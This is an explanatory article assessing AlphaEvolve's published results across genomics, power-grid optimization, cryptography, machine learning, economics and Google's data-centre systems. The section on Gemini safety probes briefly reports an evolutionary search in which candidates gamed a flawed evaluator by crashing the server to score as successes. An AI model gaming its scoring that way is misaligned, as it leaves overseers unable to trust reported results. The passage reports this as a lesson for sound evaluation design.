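| Processing speed up from about 16 to 18 billion bases an hour | Earlier Revio software | More efficient computation |
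| Cost of a human genome down from about $500 to $345 | Previous chemistry with single-use cells | Reusable cells |

In its press release of 26 May, PacBio (2026) credits the DeepConsensus updates, including AlphaEvolve's contribution, with gains in both accuracy and processing speed. But a loss function is used only in training, so the banded loss can't make the finished model faster. PacBio's technical overview explains the speed gain more clearly, attributing it to a leaner model, less precise arithmetic and newer software for running neural networks. Google had been working on DeepConsensus's speed for years. *Knowledge distillation for fast and accurate DNA sequence correction* (2022) describes training a smaller DeepConsensus to imitate a larger one, so that it could run on the sequencing instrument.

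The price of $345 per genome depends on using each SMRT Cell three times, at about $690 per use, and sequencing two genomes each time. It covers the sequencing chemicals and cells but not the instrument or the other chemicals needed. If a laboratory uses each cell only once, the new chemistry is more expensive than the old one.

Google DeepMind's post also links the improved DeepConsensus to lower costs, which is plausible because a laboratory with more accurate reads may need fewer of them. But PacBio calculated both the $500 and the $345 figures for an average of 20 reads at each place in the genome, so the difference doesn't include any saving from needing fewer reads.

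### From announcement to laboratories

The new version went to selected sites first, and PacBio announced worldwide shipping on 26 May 2026. Owners of existing Revio machines get the new DeepConsensus through a software upgrade, and it also works with the previous chemistry. PacBio's *SMRT Link release notes v26.2* (2026) still listed version 13.5 as the supported Revio software in August. PacBio describes the new training method as "available as open source". Other researchers can use such code to study the training loss, but would also need the test data and settings to reproduce the 30% reduction.

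PacBio tested SPRQ-Nx in more than 1,400 runs at 20 sites in Europe, Asia and the United States. It reported higher yields and fewer failed runs than with the previous chemistry, but gave no figure for read accuracy. Adam Ameur of Uppsala University, one of the testers, praised the simple workflow, low failure rates and lower price. Karniski (2026), writing for PacBio in *Customer success story*, reports that the university is now using the system for the Genome of Sweden project.

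Outside researchers tested an earlier version of DeepConsensus for *Chromosome-scale assembly of the wild wheat relative Aegilops umbellulata*, processing the same raw passes with it and with PacBio's older software. With DeepConsensus, the average read quality rose from 29.9 to 33.1, while the amount of usable data fell by about 4%.

That comparison is harder on Revio. *Establishing genome sequencing and assembly for non-model and emerging model organisms* explains that the instrument runs DeepConsensus itself and that users can't turn it off. A laboratory testing the upgrade on a reference sample would need several runs before and after the upgrade to separate the new model's effect from ordinary variation.

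## Test scores for power-grid and disaster-risk models

For AlphaEvolve's results on power grids and natural disasters, the public has only scores from Google's own tests, whereas laboratories with PacBio's machines can test the improved DeepConsensus themselves. The larger gain was for a neural network that proposes how to run a power grid. With AlphaEvolve's help, the share of the network's proposals that were feasible, meaning they obeyed the grid's physics and safety limits, rose from 14% to over 88%.

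### The optimal power flow problem

A grid operator has to decide how much electricity each power station should generate. The cheapest plan might overload a power line or let the voltage drop too far in some places, so the operator needs the cheapest plan that keeps the network within safe limits. Engineers call this task AC optimal power flow, after the alternating current (AC) that most grids use.

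They model the grid as a set of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Software called a solver chooses the output of every generator and the voltage at every bus. An AC voltage has a magnitude and an angle, which gives the timing of its wave relative to the others. Power consists of active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors and affects the voltage.

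Jin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, give a standard version of the problem. The solver minimizes the total cost of generation:

total cost = sum of (c₂P² + c₁P + c₀) over all generators

Here P is a generator's active power, and the three constants describe its costs. The solution has to meet these conditions:

- At every bus, generation minus demand equals the power that flows out along the lines, for active and reactive power separately.
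- On every line, (active power)² + (reactive power)² ≤ (limit)², where the limit is the most the line can carry without overheating.
- Every generator's output and every voltage stays within its own limits.

The flow on a line depends on the product of the voltages at its two ends and on the sine and cosine of the difference between their angles. The problem is hard to solve because these equations are nonlinear.

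A solution is feasible if it meets all the conditions, even if it is not the cheapest. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts (MW). A distant plant generates at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line to the town can carry only 100 MW. A local plant generates at $50. Ignoring losses and reactive power, the cheapest feasible plan takes 100 MW from the distant plant and 50 MW from the local one, at $4,500 an hour. A plan that takes 102 MW and 48 MW costs about 1.3% less, at $4,440, but it overloads the line. Taking all 150 MW from the local plant is feasible but costs $7,500. A model's feasibility rate and its costs therefore mean little unless they are reported together.

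### Why operators simplify the problem

Demand and supply change constantly, so operators would ideally solve the problem every five to fifteen minutes. *CANOS* (Piloto, Liguori and colleagues, 2024) reports that a conventional solver took 6.5 seconds for a grid with 500 buses, 84 seconds for 2,000 buses and more than 14 minutes for 10,000. Difficult conditions make it slower. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a grid model developed by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, gives the example of a synthetic Texas grid where raising demand by less than 10% increased the solving time from 24 to 83 seconds.

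Operators also have to check what would happen if a line or generator failed. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which covers 15 US states and Manitoba, examines around 10,000 possible failures every few minutes, according to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*.

Many operators therefore use a linear approximation called DC optimal power flow, which leaves out reactive power and differences in voltage magnitude. In the tests by Piloto and colleagues, solving it took 52 seconds on the 10,000-bus grid. But its solutions don't satisfy the full AC equations, so engineers often have to adjust them afterwards. The resulting plans also cost more than they need to, possibly by tens of billions of dollars a year.

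### Fast answers that need repair

A graph neural network can take the grid's layout as its input. It starts with a list of numbers for each bus, line and generator, and updates each list over a fixed number of rounds using information from neighbouring elements. It then predicts the voltages and generator outputs. A conventional solver instead refines its answer until it meets every condition, which can take hundreds of steps.

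Google DeepMind's CANOS, from 2024, is an earlier model of this kind. Researchers trained it on grids of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 buses. A conventional solver first solved 300,000 examples for each dataset, so most of the slow work happened before anyone used the model. CANOS then took 33 to 65 milliseconds per case, and the costs of its solutions were within 1% of the solver's.

The speed advantage depends partly on hardware. In *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) ran the public version of GridSFM on an ordinary processor. It took 1.3 seconds for a 2,000-bus grid, compared with 3.4 seconds for the fastest conventional solver they tried.

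CANOS's predictions always stay within the limits on generators and voltage magnitudes, because its last step squeezes each one into the allowed range. It also calculates the flow on each line from the predicted voltages, so those flows obey the laws of physics. But the power at each bus may not balance. Training penalizes imbalances but doesn't eliminate them, and a small voltage error can cause one.

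Bhan and colleagues describe a more basic obstacle, which is that the feasible solutions can form separate regions with infeasible ones in between. When demand changes slightly, the best solution may jump from one region to another. A neural network's output changes continuously, so it can't make that jump and may output an infeasible solution.

One way to repair an infeasible prediction is to keep most of the predicted generator outputs and voltages and recalculate the rest so that power balances everywhere. A single "slack" generator then makes up any difference, which can push it past its limits. The researchers tested this on the 500-bus grid, removing a line, transformer or generator from half the examples. Predictions from the better version of CANOS pushed the slack generator past its limits by an average of about 15 MW, compared with 403 MW for DC optimal power flow.

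This repair can take far longer than the prediction. On the 10,000-bus grid, it increased CANOS's total time from 54 milliseconds to almost 19 seconds, which is still about 46 times faster than the conventional solver.

The prediction can also serve as a starting point for a conventional solver. Bhan and colleagues report that this cut the number of solver steps by a factor of about 7.5 on a synthetic Texas grid. Kemabonta and colleagues trained the public version of GridSFM further, using their own method, and measured a much smaller benefit. The solver was 1.12 times faster on a Texas grid, which could be due to chance, and 1.55 times faster on a South Carolina grid. Starting from a simple DC solution worked about as well.

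### From 14% to over 88%

Google DeepMind presents the higher feasibility rate as a way to avoid "costly post-processing steps". For CANOS, the share of failures fell from 86% to under 12%, so far fewer solutions would need those steps.

The time saved depends on how the failed cases are handled. Brookhaven Lab describes a workflow for a rival model, GENCO, in which the neural network processes every case, automatic checks pick out the suspect ones, and a conventional solver handles those. If an operator used Google's network this way and the network's running time were negligible, the whole batch would run about 1.2 times faster than with the solver alone when 14% of solutions were feasible, and more than 8 times faster when 88% were. Going from 14% to 88% would save less time if the operator had a faster way to repair the failures.

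Google DeepMind's post doesn't give the size of the grid, the tolerance for small violations, the cost of the solutions or what AlphaEvolve changed. It also doesn't identify the network as CANOS or a successor. The missing cost figure matters because an evaluator that rewarded only feasibility would ignore cost, and the search could settle on needlessly expensive plans, like running the local plant at full power in the example above.

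Changing how the network is trained could plausibly produce a gain of this size. Jin and colleagues trained the same type of network with two loss functions and tested it on grids it had not seen in training. One loss only compared the predictions with the solver's answers. The other also penalized broken constraints and repeatedly adjusted the penalties during training, which reduced violations by a factor of 3 to 82.

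AlphaEvolve may instead have changed the network's structure or the processing of its output. Google DeepMind's full phrase is "other costly post-processing steps". The word "other" could mean that AlphaEvolve's change was itself such a step, but the wording is too little evidence to settle the question.

Since Kohli and Vahdat refer only to simulations, the result is an improvement to a model and not a change to a working grid.

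### Why the scores can't be ranked

Numerical software never satisfies the power equations exactly, so researchers have to decide how large an error to tolerate. Piloto and colleagues report that on the 500-bus grid, the better version of CANOS balanced active power to within 1 MW at 86% of buses. For the same predictions, the share fell to 4% with a tolerance of 0.01 MW and to 0.05% with a tolerance of 0.0001 MW.

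Those are shares of buses, whereas Google's figure is a share of solutions. A solution fails if even one bus fails, which makes larger grids harder. If each bus had a 99.9% chance of passing, independently of the others, about 61% of solutions would pass on a 500-bus grid, but fewer than one in 20,000 would pass on a 10,000-bus grid. Real errors aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

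The feasibility rate also depends on which conditions the researchers check. In one test by Kemabonta and colleagues, GridSFM was trained further on 100 solved examples from a synthetic Texas grid. Its costs were typically within 0.44% of the solver's, and 24% of its solutions overloaded a line, so 76% would count as feasible if only line limits were checked. But in at least half the cases, some bus was out of balance by 89 MW or more, so at most half the solutions could pass a balance check with any tolerance below that. On the South Carolina grid, every solution from every version of the model overloaded a line.

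Even conventional solvers can fail such a check. One of the three conventional solvers in the same study reported success on 494 of the 500 South Carolina cases, but by the researchers' measure, almost 99% of its solutions exceeded a line limit.

Kemabonta and colleagues tested GridSFM's raw predictions, but Bhan and colleagues designed the model for use with a repair step, so the two groups' results don't contradict each other. With repair, Bhan and colleagues obtained feasible solutions for a 10,000-bus grid that cost 0.57% more than the solver's.

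Many studies report the average size of the violations instead of a pass rate. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) do so in *GENCO* for their own model, which IBM Research developed with Hydro-Québec and several universities. The model was up to 81 times faster than a conventional solver. In tests on grids of 14 to 2,000 buses, its average cost was within 0.3% of the solver's, and its average violations were below 0.35% of typical power levels or limits. Averages can hide serious errors. In a related task, where the generator outputs are fixed, GENCO's average imbalance was below 1% of the average power at a bus, but its worst imbalances were often several times that average power.

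The published measures in the table have little in common. Each row gives the result for the largest grid in the test, before any repair unless Google's figure includes repair.

| Model | Source | Grid size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's network after AlphaEvolve's changes | Google DeepMind | Not given | Feasible solutions | Over 88% |
| CANOS | Piloto and colleagues | 10,000 buses | Buses with active power balanced to within 1 MW | 48% |
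| A transformer in the LUMINA benchmark | Jin and colleagues | 2,000 buses | Total violation, adjusted for grid size | 15.6, compared with 0.06 for 30 buses |
| GridSFM, trained further on 100 examples | Kemabonta and colleagues | 2,000 buses | Solutions that overload a line | 24% |
| GENCO | Puech and colleagues | 2,000 buses | Average imbalance of active power at a bus | 0.06 MW |

The test cases differ in difficulty too. The LUMINA and GENCO results come from OPFData, a public collection of solved cases that varies each customer's demand by up to 20% but never changes the generators' costs. As a result, the cheapest generators run at full capacity in most cases. Puech and colleagues regard this as a limitation, because a model can learn which generators to favour without learning how to respond to new prices. For GridSFM, Bhan and colleagues shuffled the costs among the generators to prevent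 this. A collection may also include cases with no feasible solution, in which case no model could score 100%.

Researchers would have to run the models on the same cases with the same tolerances to rank them. IBM and its partners released software for such comparisons along with GENCO. They also tested GENCO on a year of data from Hydro-Québec's network of about 1,200 buses, which brings it closer to practical use than testing on synthetic grids alone would. But Brookhaven Lab says GENCO isn't ready to replace the tools that control grids in real time.

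### Disaster-risk ratings

Earth AI is Google's family of models for geographical data. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve helped automate the optimization of these models, work that would otherwise require more trial and error by specialists. Their overall accuracy in predicting natural disaster risk then rose by 5% across 20 categories, including wildfires, floods and tornadoes. The post doesn't name the data or the baseline, or describe what AlphaEvolve changed in the models.

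If accuracy was 60% before, a relative gain of 5% would raise it to 63%, while a gain of five percentage points would raise it to 65%. The starting level also matters, because a five-point gain would remove an eighth of the errors at 60% but half of them at 90%. "Accuracy" may also mean how much of the variation between places the predictions explain, rather than the share of correct answers. Many risk ratings are numerical scores, and researchers often judge predictions of such scores this way.

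The figure also combines 20 categories. An average gain of five points could mean five points in every category, or ten points in half of them and none in the rest, so someone who works on floods would need the figure for that category.

Predicting an area's risk is different from forecasting a disaster. A risk rating describes how much harm a place can expect over the long term, while a forecast has to specify when and where something will happen. A county can have a high tornado rating and go years without a tornado. The US National Risk Index, for example, rates counties partly by their expected losses in an average year. The index is an obvious candidate for what a model like Google's would learn to predict, but the post doesn't mention it.

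Ratings and forecasts also need different tests. Researchers can check predicted ratings against existing ratings for places left out of the training data. Neighbouring counties tend to have similar ratings, so a strict test leaves out whole regions. The existing ratings are estimates, so a model that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. Forecasts have to match later events without too many false alarms.

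Google DeepMind's phrase "predicting the risk of natural disaster" suggests risk ratings, although Kohli and Vahdat's shorter version, "disaster predictions", sounds more like forecasting. Better ratings could help a government decide where to build flood defences or an insurer set its prices, but they wouldn't give anyone earlier warning of a flood.

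## Published experiments in encryption, machine learning, neuroscience and AI safety

Google DeepMind's May 2026 post lists six more uses of AlphaEvolve in one sentence, without figures: neuroscience models, "new market limits in microeconomics", neural network building blocks, cryptography, synthetic data and "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models". Some of the people thanked in the post have written papers that together cover all six. Most of those papers describe the scores, data and baselines, so readers can judge these uses better than the results on power grids and disaster risk.

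### Computing on encrypted data

Suppose a company wants an outside server to add two salaries, 30 and 40, without seeing them. The company adds a secret number to each, say 500 and 900, and sends 530 and 940. The server returns the sum, 1,470, and the company subtracts 1,400 to get 70. This method works only for addition. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data, and only someone with the key can read the result.

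But such calculations take roughly 100 to 100,000 times as much computing and memory as the same work on ordinary data. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, researchers from Google and the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to speed up two encryption schemes, TFHE and CKKS. TFHE encrypts single bits or small whole numbers, while CKKS encrypts lists of numbers at once, which suits machine learning.

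In TFHE, calculations add noise to the encrypted data, and too much noise makes the data impossible to decrypt correctly. An operation called bootstrapping reduces the noise while the data stay encrypted. AlphaEvolve started from Google's existing code for bootstrapping and from the leading TPU code for two CKKS operations, multiplication and rotation (shifting the numbers along the list). These seed programs were also the baselines, and experts had already optimized them. The evaluator timed each candidate program on a real TPU v5e chip. With 100 chips working in parallel, the search found these improvements within 24 hours:

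| Operation | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHE bootstrapping | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5 times |
| CKKS rotation | 4.85 ms | 3.71 ms | 1.31 times |
| CKKS multiplication | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms | 1.18 times |

Three changes produced the gain in bootstrapping. One made a loop handle eight steps at a time, so the chip no longer had to reload the same values at every step. Another split a large block of data in two, so the chip could load one part while it calculated with the other. The third saved the most, nearly 3 milliseconds, by no longer converting numbers between 0 and 255 into 8-bit integers. The conversion was unnecessary because the 16-bit format they were already in can represent all of them exactly.

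The researchers wrote the prompts to steer the search towards better use of the chip and away from new algorithms, so the work involves no new cryptography. When they first optimized polynomial multiplication on its own, bootstrapping as a whole got no faster. It sped up when they let AlphaEvolve change a larger part of the code and scored it on the time taken by the complete operation.

The evaluator rejected any candidate that failed its correctness tests. For TFHE, it encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. An early version of the test didn't cover every value in a small lookup table, so the researchers extended it to keep incorrect programs from scoring well. For CKKS, the evaluator compared the candidate's output with known results hidden from AlphaEvolve. The researchers also required 128-bit security, meaning the best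 known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

Such tests can't prove that the old and new programs agree on every input. The researchers say that checking this automatically is an unsolved problem, so a programmer reviews the winning program before adding it to the library. The TFHE library is open source and Google rents out TPUs, so outsiders can inspect the code and repeat the timings.

### Activation functions that work outside the lab

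Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the total. Without this function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The simplest common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GELU, from 2016, is a smoother version.

In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for activation functions that help networks deal with data unlike their training data. AlphaEvolve started from ReLU and could write any Python function within a limit on computation. For each candidate, the evaluator trained small networks on synthetic problems, such as polynomials, waves and formulas from physics, and based the score on their error outside the training range. For example, a network might train on inputs from 0 to 0.5 and be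 tested on inputs from 0.5 to 1.

The researchers then put the most promising functions into larger, established networks and trained those networks on four standard benchmarks, two of which are shown in the table. CLRS-30 tests whether a network that has learned to imitate algorithms, such as sorting, can handle larger inputs than it saw in training. ImageNet tests object recognition in photographs.

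| Function | Error on synthetic problems (× 10⁻³, lower is better) | CLRS-30 (higher is better) | ImageNet (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (seed) | 93.1 | 0.862 | 0.735 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 0.874 | 0.745 |
| GELU-Sinc (evolved) | 68.7 | 0.887 | 0.739 |
| Turbulent (evolved) | 29.8 | 0.833 | 0.610 |

Of these four functions, Turbulent did best by far on the synthetic problems and worst on both benchmarks. Its output for one number depends on the average and spread of all the numbers the network is processing at that moment. Later in the search, AlphaEvolve found more elaborate functions of this kind, which scored even better on the synthetic problems. Some also did well on CLRS-30, but they failed badly on images because they had adapted to peculiarities of the synthetic data.

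GELU-Sinc treats each number separately, and its formula is short:

GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x) × (1 + sin(πx) / (2πx))

The second factor adds a ripple that fades away from zero. Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that periodic terms help a network continue a repeating pattern beyond the range of its training data. GELU-Sinc beat ReLU by 0.025 on CLRS-30, but the existing GELU achieves about half of that gain. GELU also did slightly better than GELU-Sinc on ImageNet. The evolved function is therefore a modest improvement for one kind of task and not a general replacement.

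### Synthetic people with varied opinions

Researchers and companies use language models to play fictional people, or personas, in simulated surveys and product tests. By default, the models tend to produce agreeable characters with similar views. This is a problem for product testing because failures often involve unusual users.

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that creates personas. The program takes a short description, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a few traits on which the personas should differ. It first decides roughly where each persona stands on those traits and then has a language model write out the details. AlphaEvolve could change the prompts and code in both stages, but not the order of the stages.

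To score a program, the evaluator had it create 25 personas for each questionnaire. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, then answered the questions as each persona. Six measures showed how widely the answers spread, including the average distance between personas and the size of the largest gap that no persona filled. The search took about three days, with roughly 1,000 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro to edit the program and 25 million calls to Gemma to test the results by creating and questioning personas.

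The researchers generated 50 questionnaires and kept 10 out of the search. On these 10, the best evolved program covered 82% of the range of possible answers. Nemotron Personas, a collection based on US population statistics, covered 73%. The researchers also asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to rewrite the original program for greater diversity, and that version covered 65%. The evolved program led on all the other reported measures.

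A program could raise these scores by generating personas unlike any real person. To check for this, Paglieri and colleagues compared the answers of 100 personas with those of 1,000 real people on the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. They found that 98% of the personas fell within the human range and that together the personas covered 63% of it, compared with 54% for Claude's version and 52% for Nemotron.

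The program also worked with other language models playing the personas, reaching 75% coverage with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 81% with Qwen 3.5 27B. The evidence on free conversation is weaker because the researchers relied largely on reading examples. They did so because automatic measures don't easily separate differences of opinion from differences in writing style. In a simulated car accident, the evolved personas showed more varied emotions, including anger, while the baseline personas stayed polite and cooperative.

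### Readable models of how people and animals choose

Scientists who study learning often describe it with a short formula, such as one for how much a reward changes an animal's next choice. A neural network may predict the choices better, but scientists can tell little from its thousands of parameters about how the animal learns. A search over programs could in principle find models that predict well and are easy to read.

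In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's forerunner, to find programs that predicted behaviour in three species better than models designed by experts. However, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) reported in an early version of the study that a simple neural network still did significantly better than the programs.

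With AlphaEvolve, the programs caught up in at least one setting. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied repeated games of rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They took existing data from 411 people, who had each played up to 300 rounds against a simple computer opponent, and had four language models play under similar conditions. Each of the 15 opponents had a pattern that a player could work out and use to beat it consistently.

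AlphaEvolve evolved a Python function that predicts a player's next move from the game so far. The starting program gave each move a probability of one in three. The evaluator fitted each candidate's parameters to part of the data, then scored the candidate on the probability it assigned to the actual moves in the rest. A second score rewarded simple code.

Wang and colleagues then tested the programs on games held out of the search. The programs predicted every type of player better than a behavioural game theory model that the researchers had extended for this purpose. They predicted humans and GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, about as well as a neural network did, and they predicted Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 better than the neural network did.

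Differences between the programs may also explain why those three models won more often than people did. The program for humans counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also take into account the opponent's previous move. Against an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the simple count is useless because each move comes up a third of the time, but the more detailed count soon shows that paper always follows rock. The program for GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table of counts.

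A program can predict a player's moves well without working the way the player's mind does, and Wang and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses. The program for humans also describes an average player, so it may not fit an expert.

Google DeepMind's mention of neuroscience probably refers to a related project, since the post thanks Castro, Kim Stachenfeld and Kevin Miller. Two weeks after the post, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) published *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. It presents DataDIVER, a method that searches for short, simple programs that fit data on learning. Some of the programs' new predictions held up when the researchers checked them against existing data. That is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because a model can fit the choices it was built to predict and still be wrong about other behavior.

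### Probes that flag harmful requests

The "critical safety mitigations" appear to be classifiers for Gemini. János Kramár, Arthur Conmy and Rohin Shah, who are acknowledged in the post, worked on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether a request is harmful, in this case whether it seeks help with a cyberattack. The model computes this activity anyway when it processes the request, so running a probe costs over 10,000 times less than using a second language model to classify the request.

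A probe is useful only if it rarely interrupts ordinary users, so in the final test Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also wanted probes that could learn from short texts and still work on very long ones, because training on long texts was 22 times as expensive.

AlphaEvolve started from a known design called an attention probe and tried about 2,500 variations. Each variation's score was a similar weighted error on validation data, which were separate from the examples used to train the probes. The final test used prompts chosen to differ from both the training and validation data.

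| Classifier | Weighted test error |
|---|---|
| Attention probe (seed) | 3.53% |
| Best design found by AlphaEvolve | 2.53% |
| Best human design trained on short texts | 2.50% |
| Human design selected for further work | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge each request | 2.04% |

AlphaEvolve's design was clearly better than the basic seed design it started from. It was statistically indistinguishable from the two human designs in the table, and the selected human design beat it in 51% of resamplings of the results. AlphaEvolve arrived at much the same idea as the researchers, which was to respond to the strongest signals in a text instead of averaging over all of it.

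Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that now protect Gemini's users, but they don't say that those probes include the evolved design. They call the AlphaEvolve results "early positive results". The post makes the considerably stronger claim that AlphaEvolve is "rapidly advancing" critical safety measures.

The search also took much human work. The researchers recommend starting with small runs, checking measures that AlphaEvolve isn't optimizing, and repairing the evaluator before a larger run. In a separate search for difficult test prompts, for instance, the evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so some candidates raised their score by crashing the server. In the probe search, the later programs contained odd comments about "Holographic Attention". The researchers blame one of their own prompts, which asked for a "crazy idea".

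### A worst case for buyers and sellers

The economics result concerns a trade between one seller and one buyer. The seller knows the lowest price they would accept, and the buyer knows the highest price they would pay, but neither knows the other's limit. If the buyer values the item more than the seller does, a sale creates a gain equal to the difference. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no trading rule can capture all such gains if both sides take part freely and nobody subsidizes the deal.

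One simple rule is to toss a coin to decide whether the buyer or the seller names a price, which the other must take or leave. Suppose an item is worth nothing to the seller and is equally likely to be worth $10 or $30 to the buyer. Trading every time would produce an average combined gain of $20. If the seller names the price, they will ask for $30, because an even chance of $30 is worth $15 on average, more than a certain $10. The item then sells only half the time, so the average combined gain is $15. If the buyer names the price, they can offer almost nothing and the seller will still accept, so the average combined gain is the full $20. The coin toss therefore averages $17.50, and the ratio of the possible gain to the actual one is 20/17.5, or about 1.14.

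Economists wanted to know how large this ratio can get. In 2021, researchers found an example with a ratio of about 2.02, disproving an earlier suspicion that it never exceeds 2. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to look for an example with a higher ratio.

The researchers fixed the buyer's side so that the item has a 1/m chance of being worth at least m to the buyer, for whole numbers m up to 20,000. A seller with cost s who asks for m then makes an average profit of (m − s)/m, or 1 − s/m. This profit rises with the price, so almost every seller asks for 20,000 and hardly ever sells.

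AlphaEvolve evolved a function for the seller's costs, starting from one that made all costs equally likely. The score was the ratio itself. The winning function gives the probability that the cost is at most m:

0.2 × z^(0.15 + 0.05 sin(2πz)) + 0.8 × z⁴, where z = (m + 1)/20,001

The first term allows for some very low costs, while the second puts most costs near the top of the range. The resulting ratio is 2.0749, so the coin toss captures only about 48% of the possible gains. The researchers rounded the probabilities and then calculated the gains in exact whole-number arithmetic, so the score has no rounding errors and the rounded example proves the bound.

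The record lasted about four months. In July, *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) raised the ratio to about 2.17. In October, *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) raised it to 2.2886 with a construction that nests scaled-down copies of a cost distribution inside one another. Other researchers have proved that the coin toss always captures at least 1/e of the possible gains, or about 37%, so the true worst case is between 2.2886 and 2.72.

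### Which gains carried over

An explicit example establishes the market bound, so the bound needs no test on new data. The value of the results from the other five uses depends on how they perform outside the search.

| Use | Score in the search | Test outside the search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Running time on a TPU v5e | None on other chips | Speedup shown only on the v5e |
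| Activation functions | Error on synthetic problems | Four standard benchmarks | GELU-Sinc carried over, Turbulent did not |
| Personas | Diversity of answers to questionnaires | New questionnaires, human answers, other language models | Lead over the baselines held |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Prediction of moves, simplicity of code | New games | Lead over the game-theory model held |
| Safety probes | Error on validation data | Different kinds of prompts, including very long ones | Gain held but shrank |

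The encryption speedup is still useful to anyone with the same chip, since the researchers wanted to reduce running time. But the best way to divide data into blocks depends on a chip's memory and compiler, so the same changes could save less time or none on another chip. Removing the needless conversion is more likely to help on other chips, though nobody has published a test of this.

The activation functions had the hardest test, because the new tasks were unrelated to the synthetic problems used in the search. Choosing the function with the best search score would have given a bad result. Vitvitskyi and colleagues picked GELU-Sinc after comparing ten functions on the four benchmarks, so part of its lead may be luck, and a fifth benchmark would give a fairer estimate.

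Two other studies have smaller overlaps of this kind. Wang and colleagues used scores on held-out games to decide which simple programs to interpret, so those programs' scores are slightly inflated. In the persona study, the search never used the 1,000 people's answers, but the researchers gave Gemini the Big Five Inventory as one of four examples for writing the 50 questionnaires. The personas were therefore tested on new data in a fairly familiar format.

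The probe study separated its data most clearly, and it shows how much a search score can overstate a design's performance. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers that set its starting point. Among 2,500 designs, some score well because their random starting points happened to be good, and the search then builds on those designs. Kramár and colleagues believe a large early improvement in their search came partly from such luck. They reduced the problem by having the evaluator train each design several times from different starting points.

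## Measurements from Google's own computing systems

Google can test changes to its own computing systems on their everyday work, which is a harder test than held-out data. Its engineers have used AlphaEvolve on the software that assigns jobs to machines, the code that trains Gemini, chip designs, the Spanner database and compilers. They measured some of the changes in daily use and others only in simulators or on test machines, and it isn't always clear from the May 2026 post which were which.

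### Scheduling jobs in data centres

Borg is the software that distributes computing jobs across the machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs processing power and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free, those processors sit idle because no further job fits. Engineers call such unused capacity stranded resources.

For each job, Borg finds the machines that have room for it and ranks them, using a scoring rule along with other criteria. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using and arrived at this one:

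score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take up, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal, and their sum grows quickly as the shares move apart. A machine therefore scores well if the job would take up similar shares of its free processors and memory.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 4 processors and 80 GB free, so the shares are 0.5 and 0.1 and the score is −5.8, which ranks it below the first. The job would leave 2 processors and 72 GB free on the second machine, and much of that memory could be stranded.

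The evaluator simulated Google's data centres using records of past workloads. Google then tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing rule, and introduced it in all its data centres. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper, measurements after the change confirmed the simulated results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

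This is the best documented of Google's production results, because the results from the simulator, the held-out data and the live measurement are consistent. The change also carried little risk. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so it can't send a job to a machine without room for it. Google chose this approach over a neural network trained by trial and error, partly because engineers can read and debug a short formula.

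### Kernels that train and run AI models

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. Large matrices don't fit into the chip's fast memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles. A simple kernel that multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices using 100-by-100 tiles loads about 20 million numbers. With 200-by-200 tiles it loads about 10 million, but each tile takes up four times as much fast memory. The best tile size depends on the chip and on the shape of the matrices.

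AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile size for a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with half of these shapes, and the researchers kept the other half for testing. The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, and this speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google uses the new rule in production. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, so the multiplication is still the same.

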